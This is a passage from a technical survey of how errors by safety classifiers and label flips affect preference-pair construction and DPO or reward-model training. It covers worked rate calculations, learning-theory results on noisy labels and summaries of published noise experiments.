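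Mishra and colleagues also ran existing guards on a test set drawn from these responses. About half of WildGuard's flags and 83% of Llama Guard 3's fell on safe responses. WildGuard's false positive rate in this test still works out at only 2.7%, which would look excellent in a technical report. By the shortcut, about half the pairs built from WildGuard's verdicts would contain two safe responses, as would about 81% of the pairs built from Llama Guard 3's.

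These figures probably overstate the guards' mistakes somewhat. The reference label was based on whether the response complied with a malicious intent, but the guards were trained on other definitions of harm. Many of the malicious prompts were prompt injections, which try to override a model's instructions. The judge that supplied the labels also disagreed with each of two human annotators on 5% to 7% of an audited sample, and labelling mistakes matter more when unsafe responses are this rare.

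The base rate can change which of two classifiers is the better labeller. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2025) compared several guards on the same set of responses. Llama Guard had an FPR of 5.5% and an FNR of 41%, while its successor, Llama Guard 2, had an FPR of 10.7% and an FNR of 13%. The next table applies the four formulas to these rates.

| Guard and base rate | Correct | Flipped | Both safe | Both unsafe |
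|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, 10% | 51.7% | 2.1% | 43.7% | 2.5% |
| Llama Guard 2, 10% | 46.7% | 0.8% | 51.7% | 0.8% |
| Llama Guard, 50% | 63.7% | 2.6% | 6.0% | 27.7% |
| Llama Guard 2, 50% | 77.7% | 1.4% | 9.6% | 11.3% |

Llama Guard 2 is better by most measures, with an F1 score of 87 against the other classifier's 71. When 50% of responses are unsafe, a much smaller share of its preference pairs are wrong. When only 10% are unsafe, a slightly larger share are wrong, because nearly all the responses are safe and it wrongly flags twice as many of them as the other classifier does. It still finds more correct pairs, about 1,400 per 10,000 prompts compared with 1,000, so a developer short of data might prefer it.

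### What a spurious pair contributes to training

Training on a flipped pair pushes the model toward the less safe response. In a spurious pair, the two responses don't differ in safety, so the effect of training on it depends on how else they differ.

*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) analyses pairs of equally good responses that differ in some irrelevant feature, such as length. In its simplified model of DPO, training on such a pair changes only the weight given to that feature. If each response is equally likely to be labelled "chosen", training pushes this weight towards zero with a strength proportional to tanh(*m*/2), where *m* is the difference between the model's implied rewards for the two responses. There is no push if the model already rates the responses equally, and the push levels off once the gap is large. The researchers deliberately add such pairs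 to the training data because this makes the model rely less on irrelevant features.

Random classifier errors create pairs of safe responses in random order, since either response is equally likely to be wrongly flagged. But the responses may differ in ways that matter. If one is clear and useful and the other is vague, training on the pair pulls the model towards rating them equally.

Systematic errors are worse than random ones because they skew preference pairs in the same direction. If a classifier tends to flag the more informal of two safe answers, the informal answer is repeatedly rejected, and the model learns to avoid informality. Moya and colleagues note that collecting more data from the same source does not remove this kind of bias.

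An older result in learning theory gives a measure of how much of the safety signal is left. Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama (2019), in *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels*, study a learner that compares items from two pools, one meant to hold only positives and the other only negatives, when each pool contains some of the wrong kind. They show that the average loss splits into the loss on clean pairs, multiplied by a factor below one, plus extra terms for the reversed pairs and the two kinds of same-class pair. If the pools are the chosen and rejected responses, the factor is

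$$P(\text{safe} \mid \text{chosen}) - P(\text{safe} \mid \text{rejected}) = 0.977 - 0.36 \approx 0.62$$

at a base rate of 10%, and about 0.77 at a base rate of 50%. It equals the share of correct pairs minus the share of flipped ones.

The extra terms affect training because DPO's logistic loss is not symmetric, meaning that the losses for a score gap *z* and for −*z* do not always add up to the same number. With a symmetric loss, the extra terms would be constants and have no effect. The two logistic losses add up to 1.39 when the gap is zero and 2.25 when it is 2, so training on same-class pairs in random order pushes the model to rate their responses alike. Moya and colleagues describe the same effect.

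### Errors and risks that responses to one prompt share

The calculation so far unrealistically assumes that every prompt has the same base rate of harmful responses. In the tests by Mishra and colleagues, only 509 of the 6,000 prompts, or 8.5%, drew a harmful response from any of the seven models. If the same number of harmful responses had been spread at random over the prompts, about 23% would have drawn at least one. For the 91.5% of prompts that drew only harmless responses, any preference pair built from those responses would have been spurious, the result of a false positive.

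Suppose a model writes unsafe responses half the time on a fifth of prompts and never on the rest. The average base rate is still 10%. The risky prompts produce pairs in the proportions shown in the 50% column of the first table, and the others produce only both-safe pairs. Overall, 44% of the kept pairs are correct, 46% are both safe, 9% are both unsafe and fewer than 1% are flipped. The share of correct pairs is much lower than the 62.5% expected if every prompt had a 10% base rate.

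The shortcut also fails here, giving an unsafe share of 2.3% among the chosen responses when the actual share is 9.8%. Risky prompts yield pairs five times as often as other prompts, so the chosen responses are no longer a random sample of everything the classifier passed. A developer can avoid the problem by estimating the shares separately for risky and ordinary prompts, or by having people check a sample of the finished pairs.

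The classifier's errors may depend on the prompt too. Iyengar found that the error rates of LLM judges on science questions varied with the difficulty of the question. A safety classifier might similarly make the same mistake on every response to a prompt that sounds dangerous. Two safe responses to such a prompt are then likely to get the same wrong verdict, and the developer drops them. If the errors on two safe responses have a correlation of ρ, the chance that the classifier flags exactly one of them falls to

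$$2\,\text{FPR}(1-\text{FPR})(1-\rho)$$

A correlation of 0.5 therefore halves the number of both-safe pairs. The same formula holds for missed unsafe responses, with the FNR in place of the FPR.

In the extreme case, the example classifier flags every safe response on 5% of prompts, misses every unsafe response on 20% of prompts, and makes no other mistakes. If these two groups of prompts overlap only by chance and the base rate is 10% throughout, the spurious pairs disappear. The developer keeps 1,386 pairs from 10,000 prompts. The classifier's FPR and FNR are the same as before, but 98.7% of the pairs are now correct, compared with 62.5% before.

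The improvement comes with narrower coverage. There are 1,368 correct pairs, the same number as with random errors, but all of them come from the 76% of prompts on which the classifier has no blind spot. The other 24% contribute only 18 flipped pairs. If the blind spots fall on particular subjects, the model gets no training signal on those subjects, and checking the finished pairs will not reveal this because there are no pairs to check. The developer has to compare the subjects of the kept pairs with those of the original prompts.

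*Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (Lyu and Rahmani, 2026) describes a pipeline in which such gaps are visible. A language model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, records simple facts about the prompt, such as its topic and whether it asks for step-by-step instructions, and about each response, such as whether it is a refusal. Fixed rules turn these facts into one of five verdicts, and the response with the higher-ranking verdict becomes the chosen response. On a test set of 200 prompts, the model failed to classify eight because it answered with a refusal or a message of support instead. All eight were among the 22 self-harm prompts marked as harmful, so this pipeline would have lost over a third of that group. The model classified all 19 self-harm prompts that only looked unsafe.

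No such failure occurred among the 356 prompts that supplied the training pairs. This is weak reassurance, because those prompts were selected from ones that had already yielded a pair.

Lyu and Rahmani's pipeline uses the same reading of a prompt to judge all responses to it. In an earlier version, the model read the prompt again with each response, and its two readings differed in 291 of 481 pairs. Sharing one reading prevents pairs that arise only because the model understood the same prompt in two ways. But if the shared reading is wrong, it is wrong for every response, and when verdicts treat refusals separately, this can reverse pairs instead of removing them. For example, when a history student asks about a poisoning, an informative answer should be preferred to a refusal. If the model decides that the student wants instructions, then under the rules the refusal counts as justified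 and the answer as harmful, so every pair of an answer and a refusal for that prompt is reversed. Compared with the majority view of six human raters, the model wrongly recorded a request for instructions on 43 of 182 prompts and never missed a real one.

### Ranking by score

Many pipelines rank responses by a score instead of using a yes-or-no verdict. A ranking produces a pair from almost every prompt, including those whose responses are all safe. If each prompt has two responses, and each response independently has a 10% chance of being unsafe, 81% of pairs contain two safe responses, 18% contain one of each and 1% contain two unsafe ones, however accurate the judge is.

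Not all same-class pairs are mistakes, since a judge may be right to prefer a safe answer with a clear warning to a safe answer without one. But "chosen" then means only "safer". Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) point out in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* that in the PKU-SafeRLHF data, which rank responses this way, the chosen response is often harmful itself.

When the example classifier judges one safe and one unsafe response, it gives both the same verdict 23% of the time. A developer who keeps only pairs with different verdicts drops these pairs. If the developer keeps them and breaks the ties at random, half will rank the unsafe response higher, and the flip rate rises from 1.3% to 12.5%.

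Scores usually carry more information than verdicts, so a scoring judge should do better than chance on such cases. The standard measure of how well it ranks responses is the AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen unsafe response a higher risk score than a randomly chosen safe one. If the developer ranks every pair, the flip rate on pairs with one safe and one unsafe response is 1 − AUC. Requiring a minimum gap between the scores, as the LLM-jp team did, once again lets the developer drop doubtful pairs.

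The published AUC may be too optimistic, because it usually compares responses to different prompts. A judge can do well on that test just by giving higher risk scores to all responses to dangerous-sounding prompts, which does not help it rank two responses to the same prompt. Iyengar measured the difference for a language model that scores proposed software fixes. Its AUC was 0.79 with all tasks pooled and 0.75 within tasks. The model would therefore misrank 25% of pairs within a task, rather than the 21% that the pooled figure suggests. The difference may be larger or smaller for safety judges, but a developer can measure it by computing the AUC separately for each prompt.

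### Picking the extremes of many samples

Developers often sample many responses and keep only the two with the highest and lowest scores. *BEACON* (2025), a paper on deciding when to stop sampling, describes a typical version in which a reward model scores 16 responses per prompt, and a prompt whose responses all score the same produces no pair. Developers do this because a larger sample is more likely to contain a real contrast. If 10% of responses are unsafe, a sample of two includes at least one unsafe response 19% of the time, and a sample of 16 does so 81% of the time.

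Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024), in *West-of-N*, give a theoretical argument for the method. Suppose a labeller estimates the probability that one response is better than another, and its estimate is never off by more than δ. As the number of samples grows, the best-versus-worst pair is then correct with a probability of at least 1 − 2δ, or 90% if δ is 5%. In their experiments, adding best-versus-worst pairs to the training data improved the accuracy of reward models at least as much as adding a similar amount of human preference data.

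The guarantee holds only if no score is ever off by more than the stated amount. A safety classifier with a 5% FPR can be completely wrong about that 5%, and searching for the most extreme score tends to find those errors. Suppose a scorer gives its maximum risk score to 1% of safe responses. On a prompt whose responses are all safe, the chance that at least one gets this score is 2% with two samples, 15% with 16 and 47% with 64. Whenever this happens, the developer gets a pair with the widest possible score gap and a harmless response as the rejected one.

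Whether using extreme scores helps overall depends on how many of the scorer's mistakes are confident ones. Iyengar proves that when a system always submits the top-scoring answer, its success rate approaches the precision at the very top of the score range as the number of samples grows. Suppose 10% of the responses to a prompt are unsafe and the scorer gives 30% of these the maximum risk score. If it also gives that score to 1% of safe responses, 23% of the responses with the maximum score are safe and so wrongly flagged, which is better than the 36% among all of the example classifier's flags. If it gives the maximum score to 3% of safe responses, 47% of the responses with that score are safe. The scorer could have the same overall FPR of 5% in both cases.

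Iyengar's data show the effect going both ways. On one set of mathematics problems, choosing the top-scoring answer got 86% to 93% right, compared with about 81% when LLM judges accepted or rejected each answer. On a set of difficult science questions, it got only about 43% right, compared with 46% to 49% from a single judge's verdict. A third of the wrong mathematics answers fooled at least six of eight judges, and a developer who samples more answers is more likely to draw one of these.

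Experiments with DPO suggest that the rejected response needs to be selected more carefully than the chosen one. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained four models on pairs made from each prompt's highest- and lowest-scoring responses, and raised the number of samples per prompt from 5 to 200. The models did not get consistently better at following instructions, and several got worse. The researchers then tried all 21 pairings of seven points in the score range, including the highest and lowest scores. The best results came from rejecting a response about two standard deviations below the prompt's average score instead of the lowest-scoring one. For one Llama model, this beat the usual method by about three percentage points. A simpler approximation, choosing the best of all the samples and rejecting the worst of only five, also worked.

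Mislabelled responses at the bottom of the range could explain this result, but Xiao and colleagues did not check the labels. They suspect overfitting, because the highest-versus-lowest pairs gave the lowest training loss but a worse final model. Very low-scoring responses may be too easy to tell apart from good ones. The scores measured general quality, so the best cut-off for safety scores could be different. A developer can check for mislabelling by having people label a sample of the responses that the selection rule picks, because error rates for ordinary responses are a poor guide to error rates at the extremes.

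### A fixed refusal against a flagged answer

In some pipelines the chosen response is always a refusal, as with the Index team's small model. *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment* (2025) describes another, in which one model wrote refusals from a fixed template and a second, weakly aligned model answered the same harmful requests compliantly to supply the rejected responses. If a classifier decides which answers to use as rejected responses, each pair depends on a single verdict, and the four-way count no longer applies. One false positive is enough to create a pair that ranks a refusal above a safe answer.

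## What random label flips do to a reward model and to DPO, in theory

Random flips weaken the preference a model learns, but on average they do not reverse it as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong. The example classifier's flip rate is 1.3% when tied verdicts are dropped and 12.5% when ties are broken at random. Both rates are far below half, but they lead to preferences of very different strength.

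### Learning from labels that are sometimes wrong

The basic result comes from *Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988), in which a hypothetical customs official learns to spot smugglers from a series of searches. Each search has the same chance ε of giving the wrong result, whoever the traveller is. The official has a finite list of possible rules and picks the one that disagrees with the fewest results.

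The correct rule disagrees with a share ε of the results, since only mistaken searches contradict it. A rule that is wrong about a share *d* of travellers disagrees with more of them:

$$\varepsilon + d\,(1-2\varepsilon)$$

If 20% of the search results are randomly flipped, the correct rule disagrees with 20% of them on average, and a rule that is wrong about 10% of travellers disagrees with 26%. If 40% are flipped, the figures are 40% and 42%. The correct rule still disagrees with fewer results on average, but the gap is a third as wide, so the official needs about nine times as many searches to identify the correct rule reliably. If 50% are flipped, every rule disagrees with half the results on average, and no amount of data helps.

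These results depend on the errors being random. Angluin and Laird contrast their result with Kearns and Li's work on errors that an adversary chooses. If an adversary controls 5% of the examples, no method can guarantee an error rate of 5% or less. A safety classifier's systematic errors do not cancel out as random ones do, although no adversary chooses them.

*Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) allows each true class its own flip rate, provided the two rates add up to less than one. If a safety classifier supplies the labels, the two rates are its FNR and FPR, so the condition is that *J* (1 − FNR − FPR) must be above zero. The paper also gives an error bound for training with a loss that corrects for the two rates, and part of this bound is proportional to 1/*J*.

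### Smaller margins in the same order

Preference learning fits the same framework. Each example is a pair of responses, and its label is either "first is better" or "second is better". Let *q* be the probability that a labeller who made no mistakes would prefer the first response. The recorded label favours the first response if the labeller prefers it and no flip occurs, or if the labeller prefers the second and a flip does occur:

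$$\tilde q = (1-\varepsilon)\,q + \varepsilon\,(1-q) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,q$$

Random label flips leave a preference probability of 50% unchanged and move all others towards 50% by the same proportion. None of them crosses 50%, so their order stays the same.

A reward model learns log-odds rather than probabilities, and *Provably Robust DPO* (Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) points out that label flips distort the log-odds. The table gives the margin (the difference in reward between the two responses) that best fits the recorded labels.

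| True preference for the better response | No flips | 10% flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.52 | 1.05 | 0.32 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 2.11 | 1.35 | 0.40 |
| 100% | no limit | 2.20 | 1.39 | 0.41 |

Random flips shrink the margins of clear preferences the most. With 10% flips, a 60% preference loses about a fifth of its margin and a 99% preference loses more than half. The difference between the margins of a 90% and a 99% preference falls from 2.4 to 0.6, so a response that is far worse than the alternative scores only a little lower than one that is merely worse.

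Random flips also stop the labels from fitting a Bradley-Terry model exactly. Suppose response A beats B 90% of the time, and B beats C 90% of the time. Without flips, each step has a reward margin of 2.20, and the two add up to 4.39 for A over C. With 10% of labels flipped, each step's margin falls to 1.52. These add up to 3.03, but the labels for A against C imply a margin of only 2.09, so no set of three rewards fits all three comparisons. If the comparisons are equally common, the best fit is about 1.28 per step, which keeps the order but gets every margin wrong.

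The bottom row of the table matters most for safety, because a labeller who made no mistakes would always prefer the safe response to the unsafe one. If a share ε of such labels are flipped at random, the average DPO loss at a margin *m* is

$$-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(m) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(-m)$$

Correct labels push the margin up with a force of (1−ε)(1−σ(*m*)), and flipped labels push it down with a force of εσ(*m*). The two forces balance when σ(*m*) = 1−ε, which gives

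$$m = \ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

Without flips there is no balance point, and the margin keeps growing for as long as training continues.

In DPO, the margin is β times the change in the log-probability ratio between the two responses, so dividing the margin by β shows how far the model moves. The next table assumes that 10% of the starting model's responses are unsafe and that every comparison of a safe response with an unsafe one reaches the balance point.

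| Flip rate | Margin | Change in log ratio, β = 0.1 | Change in log ratio, β = 0.5 | Odds of a safe response multiplied by, β = 0.5 | Unsafe responses after training, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3% | 4.33 | 43.3 | 8.7 | 5,776 | 0.002% |
| 10% | 2.20 | 22.0 | 4.4 | 81 | 0.14% |
| 20% | 1.39 | 13.9 | 2.8 | 16 | 0.7% |
| 40% | 0.41 | 4.1 | 0.8 | 2.25 | 4.7% |

In the last row, the model ranks every safe response above every unsafe one, so a test of ranking accuracy would not reveal that it still gives an unsafe response about one time in 21.

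A smaller β would make up for the shrinkage if safety were the only aim. Even with 40% flips, training with β = 0.1 raises the odds of a safe response by a factor of about 58. But developers usually train for helpfulness too, and a smaller β increases both the safety and helpfulness margins. If the helpfulness labels contain fewer flips than the safety labels, the safety margins shrink more, and the model will accept more risk for the same gain in helpfulness than the developer intended.

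*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that if a reward ranks all responses in the correct order, even by small margins, the best policy for that reward has a higher average true reward than the starting model. The theorem holds for any β above zero but does not give the size of the improvement. To guarantee the correct order, the paper assumes unlimited data, a model flexible enough to fit it, and training pairs that cover every possible comparison.

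Natarajan and colleagues cite a proof by Long and Servedio that methods based on a convex potential, a broad class of smooth losses, are inherently ill-suited to random label noise. DPO's logistic loss is convex in the margin. The proof doesn't contradict the formulas above, because they let each comparison's margin vary independently. But a model that has to fit many comparisons with few adjustable weights may rank the responses in some of them in the wrong order.

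### The cost in extra pairs

More data does not undo the shrinkage. A developer who runs ordinary DPO on a million pairs with 20% flips gets a very precise estimate of a margin that is too small. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues propose a modified loss, robust DPO, which removes the distortion on average if the developer knows the flip rate. The remaining error comes from having a limited number of pairs. With *d* trainable parameters and *n* pairs, and leaving out factors that depend on β and the features, the error is at most of the order of

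$$\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

Flip rates of 10%, 20% and 40% raise this bound by factors of 1.25, 1.67 and 5. Because the error falls in proportion to 1/√*n*, keeping the bound the same requires 1.6, 2.8 and 25 times as many pairs.

The bound suggests an answer to a practical question from the previous section, whether to drop tied verdicts or break them at random. Take 100 pairs of one safe and one unsafe response. If the developer drops ties, the example classifier leaves 77 pairs with a flip rate of 1.3%, which are worth about as much as 73 pairs without flips. If the developer breaks ties at random, all 100 remain, but with a flip rate of 12.5% they are worth only about 56. Dropping the ties is better, even though it discards almost a quarter of the data. (With ties broken at random, 1−2ε is exactly *J*, here 0.75, so the bound grows with 1/*J*, as in the result by Natarajan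 and colleagues.)

The proof assumes that the flip rate is known and that every pair has the same chance of a flip, whatever it contains. The simplest form of the bound also assumes a log-linear policy, in which training adjusts only the weights on a fixed set of features, much like training only a language model's last layer. For a general neural network, the bound has an extra term that does not vanish as the data grows. The proof also requires the starting model's responses to vary along every feature that matters, because training cannot learn a preference about a feature from pairs that never differ on it.

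This is an upper bound, so flips may do less harm than it suggests. It applies only to robust DPO, so it doesn't guarantee anything for a developer who trains with the ordinary loss.

### Why a short training run can ignore many flips

*How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) reports a more encouraging result for ordinary DPO. It measures the share of new pairs that the trained model ranks wrongly, regardless of the size of the margins.

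When preference pairs are very alike, each label acts as a vote on the same question. If 40% of labels are flipped at random, the majority of 11 votes is wrong about 25% of the time, the majority of 101 about 2% of the time, and the majority of 1,001 almost never. At the start of DPO training, the model moves in the average direction of all the labelled examples. Flipped examples point the opposite way and cancel some of the others. With a flip rate of ε, this multiplies the length of the average step by 1−2ε but leaves its direction almost unchanged if there are enough examples.

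Im and Li prove this for a simplified language model. The prompts form two clusters when the model represents them as vectors. In one cluster a certain one-token response is better, and in the other cluster a different token is. The proof covers training of the last layer only, and it stops early, while the loss is still within a constant factor of its starting value. Under these conditions, the share of wrongly ranked pairs stays close to zero for every flip rate up to

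$$\frac{1}{2} - O\!\left(\frac{2+\gamma}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}}\right)$$

Here *N* is the number of examples and γ measures how tightly each cluster is packed. With more examples or tighter clusters, the limit moves closer to one half. When the flip rate is near one half, the share of wrong rankings rises roughly linearly to 50%. If the clusters are loose or close together, the number of examples needed grows at least as fast as 1/(1−2ε)², the same factor as for robust DPO.

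The theorem explains the shape of the curve well, but its constants are useless in practice. The formal version requires cos φ to be below 0.2, where φ is half the angle between the two clusters, and tan φ to be at most √(log *N*). Both conditions can hold only if *N* is above e²⁴, or about 26 billion pairs. In Im and Li's simulations, the same shape appeared with 200 to 2,000 examples, so the real threshold is probably far lower.

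Pairs of long answers are also very different from one-token responses. Two answers to a dangerous question may differ in dozens of ways besides safety, and the pairs may not form two neat clusters. Im and Li suggest checking how well separated the data are in the model's own representation before training, because the same pairs can be well separated in one model and poorly separated in another.

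Random flips are most dangerous for rare kinds of harm. A dataset of 50,000 pairs may contain only a dozen on one such harm. If those pairs have little in common with the rest, a high flip rate could easily reverse the majority vote among them, even though the overall ranking accuracy would hardly change.

### Swapping positions does not swap FPR and FNR

So far, every label has had the same chance of being flipped. An LLM judge might instead favour whichever response comes first, so it would rarely make a mistake when the first response is better, but often when the second is.

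Nishimori and colleagues prove a lemma that reduces these two flip rates to one. A reward model or DPO scores a pair by the difference between two rewards. If a developer swaps the two responses, this difference changes sign, and so does the label, which leaves the loss exactly as it was. The developer could therefore swap the responses in a random half of the pairs without affecting training. Afterwards "first is better" and "second is better" are equally common, and both have the same flip rate:

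$$\varepsilon = \pi\,\varepsilon_1 + (1-\pi)\,\varepsilon_2$$

Here π is the share of the original pairs in which the first response is better, and ε₁ and ε₂ are the flip rates for the labels "first is better" and "second is better". In the paper's example, the first response is better in 80% of pairs, and those labels never flip. The labels of the other 20% flip half the time, so the common flip rate is 10%.

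This average applies to each comparison only if a response's position is unrelated to its content, which a developer can ensure by randomising the order before the judge reads the pair. The condition fails in the example Nishimori and colleagues use to motivate unequal rates, where an annotator favours GPT-4's responses over GPT-3's, whatever their quality. That bias follows the response when it changes places, so pairs in which GPT-3 wrote the better response keep a high flip rate even when the order is randomised. The researchers acknowledge that their analysis leaves out errors that depend on content.

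The classifier's error rate also depends on content. The FPR applies to safe responses and the FNR to unsafe ones, regardless of their position in the pair. Suppose a developer pairs each answer with a refusal and labels the answer as preferred if the example classifier calls it safe, and the refusal as preferred otherwise. When the answer is safe, the label is wrong 5% of the time, and the margin in favour of answering settles at 2.94. When the answer is unsafe, the label is wrong 20% of the time, and the margin in favour of refusing settles at 1.39. If 10% of the answers are unsafe, the average error rate is 6.5%. Applying that rate to every pair would predict a margin of 2.67 in both cases, which overstates how strongly the model will learn to refuse.

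Unequal rates can even reverse an order. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) gives the general formula for two rates. If a type of answer is truly unsafe with probability *p*, the labels favour refusal with probability

$$(1-\text{FNR})\,p + \text{FPR}\,(1-p) = 0.05 + 0.75\,p$$

If a type of answer is unsafe 55% of the time, refusal should win most comparisons, but the labels favour it in only 46%. Natarajan and colleagues derive the unsafe rate above which most labels favour refusal, (½ − FPR)/*J*, which is 60% here instead of 50%. For a classifier with the two rates exchanged, an FPR of 20% and an FNR of 5%, it would be 40%. The first classifier's labels train a model to answer some borderline requests that it should refuse, and the second's train it to refuse some that it should answer.

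When the classifier judges both responses, as in the simplest pipeline, swapping its false-positive and false-negative rates leaves both *J* and the flip rate unchanged but can greatly change the number of spurious pairs. With an unsafe base rate of 10%, the classifier with the higher FPR would produce about 2,590 both-safe pairs from 10,000 prompts, compared with 770 for the original. The share of correct pairs would fall from 62.5% to 34%.

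### Memorising the flipped pairs

Correct and flipped labels balance each other only if the model treats similar pairs alike. In a real dataset, each pair usually appears once, with one label, right or wrong. A large model can learn details that identify individual pairs, such as an unusual phrase, and use them to fit each label separately. The margin on a flipped pair then grows in the wrong direction.

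The DPO loss encourages this because its gradient is largest on pairs that the model ranks opposite to their labels. With 10% flips, the gradients from the correctly labelled and flipped pairs cancel at a margin of 2.20, where the flipped tenth of the data contributes half of the total gradient magnitude. A model that has learned the general rule can reduce its loss further only by learning the flipped pairs one at a time.

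Nishimori and colleagues trained a small image network for 100 passes over 10,000 pairs of handwritten digits, with the larger digit usually labelled as better. With the standard logistic loss, its accuracy on new pairs fell from 89.8% without additional flips to 58.3% with 40% of labels flipped. If the network had copied the label of one similar training pair for each new pair, its accuracy would have followed the flip formula, ε + (1−2ε) × 89.8%. That gives 82%, 74%, 66% and 58% for flip rates ε of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, and the measured figures were 81%, 74%, 66% and 58%. The agreement suggests that the network had almost stopped averaging over its labels. In Im and Li's theorem, this averaging protects the model.

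Language models seldom train for 100 passes, but their reward models memorise too. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) trained the same reward model on 25 subsets of human preference data, leaving each pair out of five of them, to compare how well the model predicted a choice with and without training on it. It predicted most choices well either way, and few predictions depended heavily on training on that pair. However, the reward models learned to favour responses from particular language models, and they memorised cases in which a usually preferred model lost. A flipped label creates the same kind of exception, although the study did not deliberately flip any labels.

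*Command A* (2025), Cohere's report on a language model for businesses, describes a more serious case, in which reward models memorised so much that their performance collapsed on a second pass over the same data. Cohere therefore limited the first stage of training, on about 4 million lower-quality samples, to a single pass.

A model can also memorise spurious pairs, which outnumber flipped pairs by more than 40 to one in the main example with a 10% base rate.

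Stopping early should help, but it is hard to know when to stop. In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (2025), DPO on unreliable comparisons first improved the model and then made it worse. A larger β limited the decline but also prevented much of the improvement. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) reports that the DPO loss on held-out pairs is a poor guide to when to stop, because higher losses corresponded to better win rates.

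Flips in the held-out pairs would make that loss even more misleading. With 20% flips, a model that ranks every pair correctly with a margin of 1.39 has an average loss of 0.50. If its margins grow to 4, its rankings are still correct, but its loss rises to 0.82, worse than the 0.69 of a model that has learned nothing. Accuracy on the same pairs is a more reliable measure of ranking. Random flips would lower a perfect score to about 80%, but with enough pairs the model that ranks best would still score highest.

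## Experiments that flip preference labels on purpose

Researchers who reverse 10% to 30% of preference labels at random usually find that plain DPO gets somewhat worse but still works. Most of the decline occurs as the flip rate approaches 50%, as the theory predicts. But these experiments mostly measure general quality or ranking accuracy, which are poor measures of how often the trained model would give a harmful answer.

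*Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* describes a version of the standard experiment in which researchers swap the chosen and rejected responses in each training pair with probability ε and change nothing else. They reuse the same swaps for every training method, so that no method gets an easier dataset by luck.

### Noise from 5% to 50%

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, tested the whole range of label noise on T5-Large, a 770-million-parameter model. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset and answering users in dialogues from Anthropic-Helpful, a part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF preference data. For each prompt, the fine-tuned model wrote eight responses, which the researchers grouped into four random pairs. A larger reward model,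 trained on human preferences, labelled the pairs, and the researchers corrupted a set share of its labels. After training the model using DPO with β = 0.5, they used the same reward model to compare its responses with the starting model's.

The same reward model supplies both the labels and the final verdicts, so at 0% noise the labels contain no errors by that model's standard. But the experiment cannot detect any flaw in the reward model itself.

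Below 30% label noise, each extra 10 percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Models trained with 45% noise still beat the starting model more than half the time. At 50% noise, where the labels contain no information, training made the model slightly worse. A larger β did not reduce the harm and sometimes lowered the win rate further.

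Part of the steepening may arise because win rate does not fall in proportion to quality. If a model's lead over its opponent on the Bradley-Terry scale shrinks from 3 to 2, then to 1, then to 0, its win rate falls from 95% to 88%, 73% and 50%. Equal losses of quality therefore lower the win rate by 7, 15 and 23 points, so a model that starts far ahead can lose a good deal of quality before its win rate drops much.

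### Later results with larger models

Studies with larger models have also found gradual losses. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health*, trained Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, on UltraFeedback, a large set of general-purpose comparisons. They used GPT-4o-mini to compare the model's responses with the dataset's chosen responses. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, instead compared DPO models trained on flipped labels with those trained on clean labels. The table gives the win rates of plain DPO.

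| Labels flipped | Against DPO trained on clean labels (Luo and colleagues) | Against the dataset's chosen responses (Kim and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50.0% | 43.8% |
| 10% | 45.9% | – |
| 20% | 41.7% | – |
| 30% | 34.5% | 36.2% |
| 60% | – | 27.0% |

Flipping 30% of labels lowered performance by about 15 points in one study and 8 in the other. The studies used different opponents and defined 0% flipped differently. Kim and colleagues treated a reward model's preference probabilities as the truth, so their labels reflected uncertainty even before any were flipped. If the reward model gives one response a 90% chance of being better, flipping 30% of labels lowers that to 66%. The table of margins in the previous section shows that flips weaken such uncertain preferences less than fully certain ones.

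When 60% of the labels are flipped, most are wrong, so training should push the model towards worse responses. Its win rate was low, at 27%, but the comparison didn't include the starting model, so we can't tell whether training made the model worse.

Ji and Wan (2026), in *TLRS-DPO*, worked mainly with Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. When they flipped 20% of labels, plain DPO's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of instruction following, dropped by 8.7%. They do not say whether this means percentage points or a percentage of the original win rate. Either would be consistent with the 8-point loss Luo and colleagues found at the same flip rate. All three papers propose corrected losses and report that their method holds up better than plain DPO at the highest noise levels they tried.

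### A labeller that is wrong 40% of the time

In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) got wrong labels from an imperfect classifier rather than by flipping labels deliberately. They trained a probe, a very simple classifier that reads a language model's internal activations, on 500 human-labelled pairs and used it to label about 50,000 pairs from HH-RLHF. The probe agreed with the human labels only 57% to 62% of the time, so roughly 40% of its labels were wrong by that standard.

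They used these labels to train five models, from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters, with four methods. The methods were DPO, IPO (which trains toward a fixed margin instead of an ever larger one), KTO (which learns from single responses marked good or bad) and CPO (another contrastive method). A language model then compared each resulting model with one trained by the same method on the human labels. The ranges cover the five models, and the remaining comparisons were ties.

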